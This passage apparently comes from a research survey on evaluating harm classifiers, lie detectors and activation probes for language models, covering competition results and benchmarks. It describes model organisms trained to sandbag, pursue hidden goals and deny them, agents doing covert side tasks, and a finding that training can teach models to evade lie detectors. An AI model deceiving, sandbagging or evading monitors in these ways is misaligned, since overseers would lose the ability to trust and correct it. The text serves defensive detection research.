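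A prompted model can be a hard baseline to beat. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared lie detectors in five settings. Three used Claude models trained to lie or conceal something, including one that followed instructions in a simple cipher and denied knowing about them. When the researchers quoted a model's statements back to it and asked whether they contained falsehoods, the average AUROC was 0.82. Training the model to be honest in unrelated situations and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised this to 0.88. Pushing its activations towards honesty before asking gave only 0.54. The researchers dropped truth probes after poor early results in two of the settings.

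A probe that reached 0.80 in these settings would therefore be slightly worse than asking the model. That might change for models that lie more consistently, since Wang, Treutlein and colleagues made little effort to train models that would keep up a lie when questioned in a new context.

One of their settings also shows why labels need checking. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems poorly unless the prompt contained a password. A wrong answer counted as a lie if the model solved the problem at least 75% of the time with the password and its accuracy dropped by at least 20 percentage points without it. But the model might have believed its wrong answers, so the researchers had it continue the conversation in the user's role. The simulated user claimed there was an error after 77% of the wrong solutions, which suggests that the model could recognise them, but also after 40% of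 the correct ones. Cooney and colleagues raised the same doubt about most of the model organisms they surveyed.

### Functional tests for hate speech

A classifier's average score on a test set can hide a weakness that affects only one kind of case. Software engineers avoid this problem by writing a separate test for each thing a program should do. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues adapted this practice to language processing in 2020 with a method called CheckList. In 2021 Paul Röttger and colleagues used CheckList to build *HateCheck*, a test suite for hate speech classifiers.

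The researchers chose 29 functional tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing people from organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen cover ways of expressing hate, such as threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other eleven use harmless text that resembles hate, such as a post that quotes an insult to condemn it, a slur that members of a group use about themselves, or abuse aimed at an object. The suite has 3,728 short cases. They wrote many of these as templates and filled in seven target groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people, so that they could compare a classifier's accuracy across groups. Annotators then checked the labels.

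Röttger and colleagues tested two commercial products and two fine-tuned versions of BERT, a language model from 2018. Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, correctly classified 89.5% of the hateful cases but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. SiftNinja, from Two Hat, correctly classified only 33.2% of the hateful cases but 90.2% of the harmless ones. Perspective and the BERT models did badly on reclaimed slurs and on posts that condemned hate, which suggests that they relied on keywords. The BERT models were also less accurate for some target groups than for others.

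Later suites covered ten more languages, hate expressed with emoji and, in *XSTest*, refusals by chat models. Good results on such a suite don't show that a classifier works in general, because the cases cover only the weaknesses their writers thought of. Poor results are more informative because they identify the kind of case that needs attention.

A test suite for deception detectors could include cases already known to be difficult, such as a spokesperson who answers honestly despite an instruction to mislead, a line of dialogue in a story, a sincere "I don't know", and a true but misleading answer like Mary's about Valentino. A detector could misclassify all four and still do well on a test set of plain lies and plain truths.

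### Recall at a strict threshold

Classifiers with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the strict thresholds that operators use. Suppose one classifier ranks 2% of harmless texts above every harmful text and the other 98% below. A second classifier ranks 80% of harmful texts above every harmless one, and each of the remaining harmful texts above 90% of the harmless ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.98. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the first has a recall of zero, because every text above its threshold is harmless, while the second has a recall of 0.80.

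Llorente-Saguer found large differences of this kind between real classifiers. The first two rows of the table give averages over 12 models for two ways of fitting a harm direction. The other rows give results for existing safety classifiers tested on the same prompts.

| Classifier | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Direction fitted to maximise the ranking | 0.982 | 0.797 |
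| Difference between the class averages | 0.975 | 0.706 |
| WildGuard (7 billion parameters) | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 0.994 | 0.932 |
| Latent Guard (a probe) | 0.959 | 0.576 |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 0.939 | 0.304 |

Despite an AUROC of 0.939, ShieldGemma missed about 70% of the harmful prompts at this threshold. The first two rows differ by 0.007 in AUROC but by 0.091 in recall.

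Recall at a fixed false-positive rate also depends on which harmless texts the evaluator uses. ShieldGemma's recall on the different sets of harmful prompts was between 0.80 and 0.95 when the harmless texts were everyday instructions from Alpaca, but between 0.15 and 0.31 when they were safe prompts from *XSTest*, which resemble harmful ones. The overall figures use 500 prompts from Alpaca and 250 from *XSTest*, so harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones are probably far more common in the test than in ordinary traffic.

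With 750 harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of 1% means seven or eight false alarms. The threshold therefore depends on a handful of prompts, which makes the recall figures imprecise. For the base version of Qwen2.5, the recall of the difference-of-averages direction has a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.76.

Updating a model can reduce recall much more than AUROC. Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction to the base version of Gemma 3 and tested it on the version further trained as an assistant. It had an AUROC of 0.922 and a recall of 0.175, compared with 0.979 and 0.751 for a direction fitted to the assistant version itself. An operator who monitored only AUROC could easily underestimate the need to refit the direction.

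### False alarms when harm is rare

Most conversations with a chatbot are harmless, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose an operator screens a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier with a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 80 harmful conversations and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, is

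precision = 80 / (80 + 9,999) = 0.8%

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with the same recall, there are about 1,000 false alarms and the precision is 7.4%. In general, if π is the share of conversations that are harmful, r the recall and f the false-positive rate,

precision = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)]

On a test set that is half harmful, the classifier with a false-positive rate of 1% would have a precision of 0.80 / 0.81, or 98.8%. If a developer reported only that figure, readers could not tell how the classifier performs where harm is rare.

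The false-positive rate would have to fall to 80 / 999,900, or about 0.008%, for half of the flagged conversations to be harmful. If a classifier produces no false alarms on n harmless texts, the upper 95% confidence limit for its false-positive rate is about 3/n. Confirming a rate of 0.008% would therefore require about 37,500 harmless texts without a single false alarm. With 750 texts and no false alarms, the limit would be 0.4%.

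Whether a precision of 0.8% is acceptable depends on what the operator does with the flagged conversations. Blocking them all would interrupt about 125 harmless conversations for every harmful one. The operator could instead pass them to a second classifier that uses more compute. If that classifier also had a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 1%, it would flag 64 harmful conversations and about 100 harmless ones, a precision of 39%. The actual precision would probably be lower, because harmless conversations that the first classifier wrongly flagged are likely to be difficult for the second to classify.

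### Causal tests of a direction

The tests so far compare scores with labels. When a classifier uses a direction in a model's activations, researchers can also change the activations along that direction and see whether the model behaves differently. They can add or subtract a multiple of the direction, which is called steering, or remove the activation's component along it, as in concept erasure.

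Suppose a model refuses a request whenever the first entry of its activation is above zero. Harmful requests have the activation (1, 1) and harmless ones (−1, −1). The second entry tracks harm perfectly, but the model never uses it. The table shows what happens to a harmful request when researchers alter its activation along three different directions, each of length 1:

| Direction v | Separates harmful from harmless | After subtracting 2v | After removing the component along v |
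|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Yes | (−1, 1), complies | (0, 1), complies |
| (0.6, 0.8) | Yes | (−0.2, −0.6), complies | (0.16, −0.12), refuses |
| (0, 1) | Yes | (1, −1), refuses | (1, 0), refuses |

A probe could use any of the three directions and get a perfect score. The third direction has no effect on what the model does. The second passes the steering test because a large enough push along it also shifts the first entry, but the model still refuses when researchers remove the second direction. Steering shows that a direction can change the behaviour, while removal tests whether the model depends on that direction. Removal can mislead too, because a later layer of a real model may rebuild the missing information.

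A direction for refusal in chat models has passed both kinds of test. As Llorente-Saguer recounts, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that removing this direction stops a model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

The evidence about harm directions is weaker. Llorente-Saguer removed the harm direction obtained from the last token and fitted new probes. AUROC fell by between 0.19 and 0.40 when the new probe also used the last token, but changed by at most 0.02 when it used the highest values across the prompt. These experiments measured how well probes could still detect harm, not how the models behaved, so Llorente-Saguer does not claim that the models use the directions the probes found.

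A monitor can detect a behaviour using a direction that doesn't cause it, just as a smoke detector works although smoke doesn't cause the fire. But if the direction is only a by-product of the behaviour, further training might break the link between them. There is more reason to expect the link to last if the model depends on the direction to produce the behaviour. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that training with a lie detector can make a model more honest or teach it to evade the detector.

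A causal result also doesn't measure how often a probe raises false alarms. Shah and colleagues' probes shared a direction that affected whether a jailbreak succeeded, yet one of the probes gave a high score to a chef's "cooking weapons".

### Aletheia's Quest

In July 2026, a competition called Aletheia's Quest compared lie detectors from many research teams. Its organisers were Cadenza Labs, a research group, and the National Deep Inference Fabric, which gives researchers access to the activations of large models. According to Cadenza Labs' announcement, *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), nine independent teams produced the data sets in advance. Knowing falsehoods counted as lies, and the final ranking would depend on the average AUROC across held-out test sets. In *Red Team*, its call for data sets, Cadenza Labs asked for lies that the models had produced themselves and offered each selected team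 a $10,000 stipend.

EleutherAI, another research group, competed and later described the contest. Nineteen teams submitted detectors for models from three families, with 27 to 120 billion parameters. In the black-box track, a detector could read the conversation, query the suspect model, and use a smaller trusted model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as a judge. In the white-box track, it could also use the suspect model's activations and output probabilities. Detectors had no internet access and at most 30 minutes for each data set of 400 examples. During the month, teams could see their scores on two validation sets, Iris and Notus.

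The table gives AUROCs on these sets, averaged over the three model families:

| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' prompted judge | 0.961 | 0.556 |
| Organisers' best probe | 0.746 | 0.543 |
| EleutherAI, black-box | 0.966 | 0.885 |
| EleutherAI, white-box | 0.987 | 0.903 |

The organisers' judge had almost solved Iris before the contest began, so Iris was of little use for comparing good methods. Notus was more useful because the baselines did little better than guessing on it.

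EleutherAI's black-box detector ran the judge four times on each transcript:

1. The judge answers the user's question without seeing the suspect model's final reply.
2. It rewrites the reply as a numbered list of factual claims.
3. It decides whether the reply is honest or deceptive.
4. It decides again with the two options in the opposite order, which reduces any preference for the first option.

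The white-box version also prompted the suspect model to judge its own conversation as if someone else had written it. It used a linear probe only when the conversation involved tools and the judge found no factual claims to check. These additions raised the mean AUROC from 0.926 to 0.945. On the last day, SAIN Groningen overtook EleutherAI in both tracks, scoring about 0.95 and 0.97. SAIN had fine-tuned a model to imitate another model's outputs and combined it with extensive prompting. Its detector processed each transcript once and finished in about 15 minutes.

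A judge can score well without detecting lies, as EleutherAI showed in a test where every reply had the same wording. The researchers found 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired all 120 with the reply "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." Three judges separated the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. But whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer the question predicted the label better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Once the researchers controlled for the judge's knowledge, the remaining signal was indistinguishable from chance. The judges had probably used their own knowledge to guess what Gemma knew. That works for trivia, but it would not help with a secret that only the suspect model knows.

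After the contest, EleutherAI tested five of its linear probes on varied data sets, including ones on sandbagging, secret keeping and hallucinations. Each probe worked very well on some sets, but on at least one it ranked honest replies as significantly more deceptive than lies.

SAIN led on the validation sets. The organisers had not yet announced the ranking on the unreleased test data when EleutherAI published its account, so the validation scores don't establish which detector works best on unfamiliar lies.

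The order may well change. If half of a set's 400 examples are lies, an AUROC of 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.011. Averaging six such results, for two data sets and three model families, reduces it to about 0.005. EleutherAI warns that submissions only a few thousandths apart could behave very differently on a new kind of deception. Luck probably raised the best validation scores too, as it can for the best of several instruction pairs, because teams could submit every 30 minutes and EleutherAI's two researchers tried about 290 detector variants during the month. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) analyzes this bias on leaderboards and reports that halving the number of tasks increases it by a factor of about √2. The remedy is to choose the winner on one set of tasks and measure its performance on another.

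*Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) compares one team's cross-validation scores with its hidden-test results in a contest on harmful content in German social media. The correlation across 24 submissions was 0.95. However, the submissions came from several subtasks, and differences in difficulty between subtasks can produce a high correlation even if cross-validation scores are little help in choosing a submission within each one. In one subtask the correlation was −0.61. The submissions with the highest cross-validation scores in that subtask led because of rare classes, which they then failed to identify in the hidden test.

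## Extending a classifier to kinds of case it has not seen

A developer whose classifier fails on a new kind of case can add more varied training data, restrict the features the classifier may use, divide the category into parts, or write a definition for a language model to apply.

### Adding styles to the training data

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, made a set of deception probes less reliable by changing the models' writing style, then tried to repair the probes with broader data. Four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give false answers. Linear probes separated the two sets of answers with AUROCs of at least 0.998. When Kumar also told the models to write in one of eight styles, such as pirate talk, slang or sarcasm, mean AUROC fell to 0.759 for the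 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, no better than guessing, for the 27-billion-parameter model.

For the repair, Kumar trained new probes on the plain answers plus answers in four of the styles, and tested them on the other four. The table gives mean AUROCs on the unseen styles:

| Model | Trained on plain answers | Trained on plain answers and four styles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.916 | 0.979 |
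| Gemma 3 27B | 0.921 | 0.983 |

Kumar concludes that the 27B probe collapsed because its training data was narrow, but most of the recovery came without the added styles. The probe that collapsed averaged 0.485 on the four styles, while the 27B probe in this table scored 0.921 on the same four before any styles were added. The two probes used different layers, because Kumar selected the layer again for the second experiment. Adding styles raised the score by another 0.062, more than three-quarters of the remaining distance to a perfect ranking.

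It is also unclear what the repaired probes detect. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had given the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. The plain probes scored these examples just as high as real lies, so they were detecting the instruction. Kumar accepts that the added styles may only have produced a more robust detector of the instruction.

### Four hypotheses about deception

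Kumar used the same models to test four hypotheses about how activations encode deception. Two of the tests used principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them.

| Hypothesis | Main evidence | Kumar's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A single direction | AUROC of 0.61–0.80 with one component, 0.91–0.99 with five; poor transfer between data sets | Rejected |
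| A subspace of several directions | Several components beat one, but none passed a significance test | Weakly supported |
| A cone, in which the opposite of a deceptive direction has no meaning | No significant components on which to test it | Inconclusive |
| A by-product of entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token | Correlation with probe scores of at most 0.454; removing it lowered AUROC by at most 0.004 | Rejected |

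The evidence against entropy is strong, but the evidence against a single direction is weaker than the verdict suggests. An ordinary linear probe, which also uses one direction, reached 0.998 on the same data. The test with one component shows that deception is not the largest source of variation in the activations, but some other single direction could still capture it.

Testing transfer is more informative. On the 27B model, a probe trained on the false answers had an AUROC of 0.147 on lies from MASK, meaning it usually scored lies lower than honest replies. This does not rule out a direction shared by the false answers and the lies, because a narrowly trained probe can rank new cases backwards even when a shared direction exists, as with negated sentences.

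The significance test is also flawed, because it could hardly have found a significant component. Kumar compared the components with those obtained after randomly flipping the signs of the difference vectors, each of which runs from an honest activation to a deceptive one. Flipping a vector's sign doesn't change how far it extends along a line, so the variance hardly changes. In one data set, a component that accounted for 90.2% of the variance still failed the test.

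### A data set of 163,016 transcripts

Hollinsworth and colleagues broadened the data much further. Their data set, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), combines 28 families of transcripts, each with its own topic or format. Nineteen families, with 76% of the transcripts, take conversations from existing data sets and add a follow-up question. The label depends on whether the final reply is false:

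| First answer | Reply to "Did you answer accurately?" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Yes | Honest |
| Truthful | No | Falsehood |
| Deceptive | Yes | Falsehood |
| Deceptive | No | Honest |

This design removes two shortcuts. "Yes" and "No" are each true in one row and false in another, and a deceptive first answer occurs with both labels. No weighted sum of these two features can separate the classes, so a linear probe succeeds only if the model has computed something closer to whether the reply is false.

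Another five families, which make up 18% of the transcripts, contain replies that models wrote themselves during deception games, under pressure to lie, or after a long conversation in which the assistant had behaved disreputably. The last four families cover cases such as misreported tool results and very long conversations. Hollinsworth and colleagues balanced the labels exactly, controlled for length and number of messages, and capped each family at 8,000 transcripts. Only 5.5% of the transcripts contain written reasoning, and most of the settings are artificial.

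They trained four kinds of probe on activations from six layers. The table describes the versions for Qwen3.5-397B. The AUROCs are for held-out FIBS transcripts, and those for the first two probes are averages over single-layer versions.

| Probe | How it works | Weights | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | Averages one linear probe per layer, at one token | 24,582 | 0.925 |
| MLPEnsemble | Does the same with small two-layer networks | 6.3 million | 0.956 |
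| EFC | Uses the mean and covariance of activations over many tokens | 3.2 million | 0.997 |
| Axial | Runs a small transformer across tokens and layers | 7.3 million | 0.998 |

Covariance can reveal differences between texts that averaging removes. Suppose one text has two tokens with activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and another has two tokens with activations (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both texts average to (0, 0), so a probe that uses only the mean gives them the same score. But the covariance between the two entries is 1 in the first text, where they rise and fall together, and −1 in the second, where they move in opposite directions.

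To apply a probe to a new transcript, Hollinsworth and colleagues often append a question and score both possible answers. If the question is "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", the contrast score is

contrast = score after "No." − score after "Yes."

If the topic of a conversation raises both scores by 0.3, subtracting one score from the other removes that increase. Subtracting one half of an instruction pair from the other removes the topic of the statement in much the same way.

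### Agents with a hidden task

Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested the probes on two benchmarks for AI agents, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. The agent works on an ordinary task for a user, and in some episodes its system prompt also gives it a hidden task. Every step from the first hidden-task action onward counts as positive. Earlier steps and all steps of honest episodes count as negative.

On SHADE-Arena the strongest probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor. On BashArena the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The text monitors were language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning or system prompt.

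At a false-positive rate of 1%, the differences were larger and less consistent. On Qwen3.5-397B, the EFC probe caught 73.0% of the positive steps in SHADE-Arena, at least 25 percentage points more than a monitor built on Kimi K3, another large open model. The table gives recall on the same benchmark for two other agents:

| Probe | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | 45.6% | 16.4% |
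| MLPEnsemble | 39.2% | 30.5% |
| EFC | 29.1% | 64.5% |
| Axial | 29.9% | 61.2% |

The simplest probe was the best on Nemotron and the worst on Kimi. The EFC and axial probes were well ahead on held-out FIBS data for both models, so those results would not have predicted this. The commercial monitor GPT-6.1 Sol slightly outperformed every probe on Kimi K3's episodes, with a recall of 65.1%.

Safety filters complicate the comparison with text monitors because they blocked some of the commercial monitors' requests. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, refused to judge about half of the positive steps by the Qwen agent and 5% of the negative ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues counted each refusal as the highest possible suspicion, so these results partly measure the filters.

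The probes also had access to more information than the text monitors, because an agent's activations can carry the hidden task from its system prompt, which the monitors never saw. But a probe that detected only the presence of a hidden task would also flag the early steps of those episodes, which count as negatives.

For the three largest models, AUROC on SHADE-Arena improved as the training set grew from about 3,000 to 152,980 transcripts, with no sign of levelling off. Performance also depended on the size of the monitored model. On Qwen3.5-2B, the best probe caught only 14.0% of positive steps at a false-positive rate of 1%.

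### Falsehoods that the transcript does not settle

FIBS mostly contains falsehoods that contradict something earlier in the transcript. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran three further tests to see whether the FIBS probes also detect other falsehoods.

In one test, a model first gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question in all ten attempts. It then saw the question again with a hint from a supposed answer key, which matched or contradicted its answer. The probe scored the model's reply to a question such as "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" For Qwen3.5-9B and larger models, the axial probe's AUROC was close to 1. Changed beliefs are less of a problem here than in a direct test for lying, because even a model that sincerely trusted the answer key would be wrong to claim that it would have answered the same way without it. But a monitor that knew the subject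 could also detect that the hinted answer was wrong.

Another test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models from Chinese companies are known to make false statements. All four probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. However, the test included only answers that a language model judged clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, and the two kinds of answer also differ in wording.

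The test with hidden goals controls for wording. It used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Seven came from Cooney and colleagues, who had found that probes did poorly on such models. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model about its own goal and about goals it did not have, so that some of its denials were lies and others were honest. The axial probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that concealed a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that deliberately made mathematical errors.

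Another comparison used two organisms that gave the same denial of the same goal, which only one of them had. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, yet the axial probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. A probe that responded only to the topic would fail this test, because both organisms were asked the same question. A probe that responded only to the organism would fail the comparison within one organism, where only the question changes.

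Still, the probe was no better overall than a simpler measure. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each organism whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to an admission and a denial. Across the eight organisms, this measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the axial probe. Although the organisms usually denied their goals, the probabilities of their replies revealed about as much as the probe did.

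Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the mathematics organism may not believe it has a hidden goal when nothing in the conversation involves mathematics. The AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when an example of the organism's deliberate errors appeared earlier in the conversation. The example may have activated the belief, but it also added evidence against the denial to the transcript, which made the test much more like the training data.

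The eighth organism promotes a fictional cloud company, but only when its system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer. The probe detected the model's false denials of this goal to enterprise customers with an AUROC of 0.997. When the model denied the goal to free users, the probe detected 2% of the denials at a false-positive rate of 2%, which is no better than chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona for free users and that this persona does not believe it has the goal. If so, probing a model before release could miss a goal that appears only with certain users.

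### Why more data helped here

Hopkins and colleagues had found that mixing more data sets did not help their fine-tuned lie detectors recognize unfamiliar lies. Several differences could explain why FIBS did better.

Hopkins and colleagues trained on about 5,000 examples at a time, and the FIBS probes were trained on up to 30 times as many. But the fine-tuned detectors improved little after their first 400 examples, so the amount of data alone is not an obvious explanation for the different results. The methods also differed. Hopkins and colleagues trained a model to change its answer to a question about lying, while a probe reads what the model has already computed and leaves the model unchanged.

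FIBS also has a narrower target, covering only statements the model knows are false. Hopkins and colleagues included flattery and misleading explanations, where a model may not know that its statement is false. The agent tests also used follow-up questions tailored to the case. On BashArena, asking about "a hidden side task" instead of anything the user had not requested raised one probe's AUROC by up to 0.12. An operator who does not know what to look for cannot tailor the question this way.

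These differences all occur together, so the comparison cannot show which mattered. The scaling curve cannot show this either, because every training set on it contained all 28 families, so it measures only the benefit of more transcripts from the same families. Al Zami and colleagues provide better evidence that variety helps. Their probes improved on unfamiliar lies when trained on several data sets instead of one.

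### Choosing features that carry over

A developer with only one source of training data can also remove features that are unlikely to work elsewhere. In the game with the secret bit, for example, deleting the entry that follows the expected answer would force a probe trained only on allies to use the bit itself.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to find such features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using role-play dialogues as training data:

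1. Average the activations over each reply, and put all entries on the same scale.
2. Compute the principal components and keep the 100 with the largest variance.
3. For each component, find the eight replies with the highest values and the eight with the lowest.
4. Have a language model describe the difference between the two groups and rate from 1 to 10 how well it would apply to other data.
5. Repeat the rating and keep the components that get the highest rating both times. No component scored above 6, and 19 scored 6 twice.
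6. Train a logistic regression on the values of those components.

For comparison, they used labelled examples from the test domain to build a near-ideal selection of components. They added one component at a time, always the one that most improved AUROC in that domain, but still trained the probe's weights on role-play. The selection needed only 8 to 15 components on average. The table gives AUROCs on two of the three test sets. On the third, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

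| Test set | All activations | 19 components chosen from descriptions | Components chosen with test-domain labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The descriptions recovered 78% of the possible improvement on insider trading and 25% on sandbagging. Keeping the 19 components with the largest variance worked much worse on both, so the benefit did not come simply from using fewer features. Choosing the components that the original probe weighted most heavily gave no improvement over that probe.

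The main components of the role-play data contained a direction suitable for a probe that transfers, but ordinary training did not find it. Yoo and Skapars used one model and one source of training data. Their rating also depends on whether a language model can recognise a useful contrast from 16 examples, and the small gain on sandbagging suggests that this becomes harder the more the new kind of deception differs from role-play.

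### Splitting the category

A developer can also train classifiers for narrower categories instead of looking for one feature that covers everything. Google's probes for cyber misuse and Anthropic's training set on biological weapons each cover a single threat. Examples in a narrower category have more in common, and the developer can collect harmless examples on the same topic, such as ordinary security questions. Natarajan and colleagues found that probes matched to particular kinds of deception usually outperformed their general probe, but developers can't build a dedicated probe for a threat that nobody anticipated.

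Another option is to split the judgement into steps instead of splitting the topics. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained guard models to state what the user wants before deciding whether the request is harmful. Annotators wrote 1,724 descriptions of intent for 1,275 prompts. To find difficult prompts, the researchers trained a classifier on part of an existing safety data set, then chose prompts from the rest whose probability of harm it estimated at between 0.35 and 0.65. The annotators' labels matched the original labels for only 72% of the prompts.

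The researchers used the descriptions in four ways:

- **Supervised training:** the model learns to write the annotator's description followed by the label.
- **Preference training:** the model learns to prefer the annotator's description and label to a wrong alternative of its own.
- **Distillation:** a larger model writes reasoning that leads to the correct intent and label, and a smaller model learns to imitate it.
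- **Reinforcement learning:** the model writes its own reasoning, intent and label, and receives a reward.

In the last method, the reward is a product:

reward = format × label × length × intent

The reward is zero if the label is wrong. If the label is right, the reward also depends on how well the description matches the annotator's, as judged by another language model.

The table gives average F1 scores over five benchmarks. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are.

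| Classifier | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 0.749 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised training | 0.792 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preference training on intents that led to a wrong label | 0.812 |
| Gemma-3-12B, distillation | 0.822 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward without the intent term | 0.818 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward with the intent term | 0.836 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.815 |

The figure for preference training comes from the run that did best on separate validation data. The mean over ten runs was 0.795, hardly better than supervised training. The clearest evidence about intent comes from comparing the two reward conditions. Both models wrote down an intent, but only one was rewarded for getting it right. Their scores differed by 0.018, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly.

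The intent reward helped most on *XSTest*, where F1 rose from 0.904 to 0.958, and on a set of real chatbot conversations, but it lowered F1 on two other benchmarks. In some of the chatbot conversations, the supervised model correctly described a harmless intent but still labelled the request harmful, apparently because of particular words, so a good description helps only if the label depends on it. About 30% of the supervised model's errors persisted under every later method Ferrao and colleagues applied, especially on disguised attacks and on requests with both harmless and harmful uses.

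An earlier system, first released in 2024, split the judgement into predicted consequences. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *SAFETYANALYST*, trained two small language models to list who might gain or suffer if a chatbot complied with a request, through which actions, and with what effects. The system then adds up the effects:

harmfulness = Σ γ · W_action · W_likelihood · W_extent · W_immediacy

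Each term is one effect on one group of people. The weights reflect the type of action and how likely, severe and immediate the effect is, while γ discounts benefits and delayed effects. Terms for benefits have a minus sign. The formula has only 28 adjustable weights, which Li and colleagues fitted to 500 labelled prompts. They report an average F1 of 0.81 on public benchmarks, compared with less than 0.72 for existing moderation systems.

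An operator can see the formula's weights and correct them by hand, which is impossible with an ordinary guard model. Some of the weights are ones an operator might question. A benefit counted for 7.59% as much as a comparable harm, and defamation had a higher weight than harm to children. Effects with a low likelihood had almost no weight, so an unlikely catastrophe would barely affect the formula's output.

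A score based on consequences can cover a request on an unfamiliar topic if the request leads to a familiar kind of injury. The system still needs to predict that injury, because the weights can't account for any effect missing from its list of predictions. The system also predicted individual people's ratings in *PLURIHARMS* less accurately than GPT-4.1 did.

### Written definitions

Developers can also define the category in words, for example in the prompt of a language model that judges each input. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model made for this purpose, reads the developer's policy, reasons about the input and returns a decision. Developers can extend the category by editing the policy, and the change applies to the next input.

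The other way to cover new kinds of case is to generate training examples from the definition, as Anthropic did for its Constitutional Classifiers. Developers list permitted and forbidden kinds of content, a language model writes examples of each, and the classifier learns from them. Changing the list requires new examples and more training, but the finished classifier doesn't have to read a long policy each time it runs. It may learn shortcuts from the examples, such as relying on the generating model's style, and it inherits that model's misreadings of the definition.

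An editable definition is most useful when the boundary of a category is undecided. If Hart's rule against vehicles in the park doesn't settle whether toy cars are allowed, someone can add a sentence about them instead of collecting hundreds of labelled examples. Editing the definition doesn't supply missing information, though. If a policy permits nurses to ask about lethal doses, the model still has to infer whether the user is a nurse.

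The extra training that produced gpt-oss-safeguard barely changed scores on ordinary benchmarks. Ferrao and colleagues measured an average F1 of 0.807 for the 120-billion-parameter version and 0.803 for the general model of the same size. These benchmarks use fixed labels based on other people's policies, so they don't measure how well the model follows a new or edited policy.

An audit by Hollinsworth and colleagues shows that even when a model applies written rules, its labels can change with how much context it sees. They had Claude Haiku 5.5 label each agent step as part of the hidden task, harmless or undecidable, and later repeated some of the judgements. Haiku repeated 95% to 97% of its labels when the input was identical, but only 52% on a set of difficult cases when it was also given the full transcript and the agent's reasoning. Most of those changes came from steps that it had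 left undecided and could now decide.

Other errors came from the labelling rules. On BashArena, almost all the honest steps that Haiku labelled as part of a hidden task involved firewalls. Two further model judgements agreed with nearly all of these labels, which suggests that the models had applied the labelling rules as written. Those rules counted removing any blocking rule as weakening the firewall, even if this did not affect incoming traffic. Rewriting the labelling rules could fix these errors, but using a better labeller would not.

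Small changes in wording can also change a model's decisions a great deal, as Fomin found with questions about hidden instructions, so a developer needs to repeat the tests on both old and new cases after each edit.

A strict threshold can also be hard to set for a prompted model. GPT-6.1 Sol rated each step's suspiciousness from 0 to 100 and often gave the maximum. On BashArena, between 4.6% and 11.9% of the negative steps scored 100 or triggered a safety filter, so no threshold could bring the false-positive rate down to 1% without letting every step through.

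### A cheap probe followed by a large model

Running a policy-reading model on every input is expensive, so operators put a cheap classifier in front of it. In such a cascade, the cheap classifier scores everything and passes only suspicious inputs to the large model. If the cheap stage costs c₁ per input, the large model costs c₂, and a share q of inputs reaches the large model, the average cost is

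cost = c₁ + q · c₂

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini costs almost nothing compared with an instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the probe sent 5% of inputs to Flash, the two together would cost about a twentieth as much as running Flash on every input. If Claude 3.5 Haiku were run on only 5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's traffic, it would add about 1.25% to the cost of running Sonnet, instead of about 25%.

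The large model removes false alarms, so the probe can use a looser threshold than it could on its own. On SHADE-Arena, the EFC probe for Qwen3.5-397B caught more positive steps as the permitted false-positive rate rose:

| False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73.0% |
| 2% | 83.3% |
| 5% | 93.6% |

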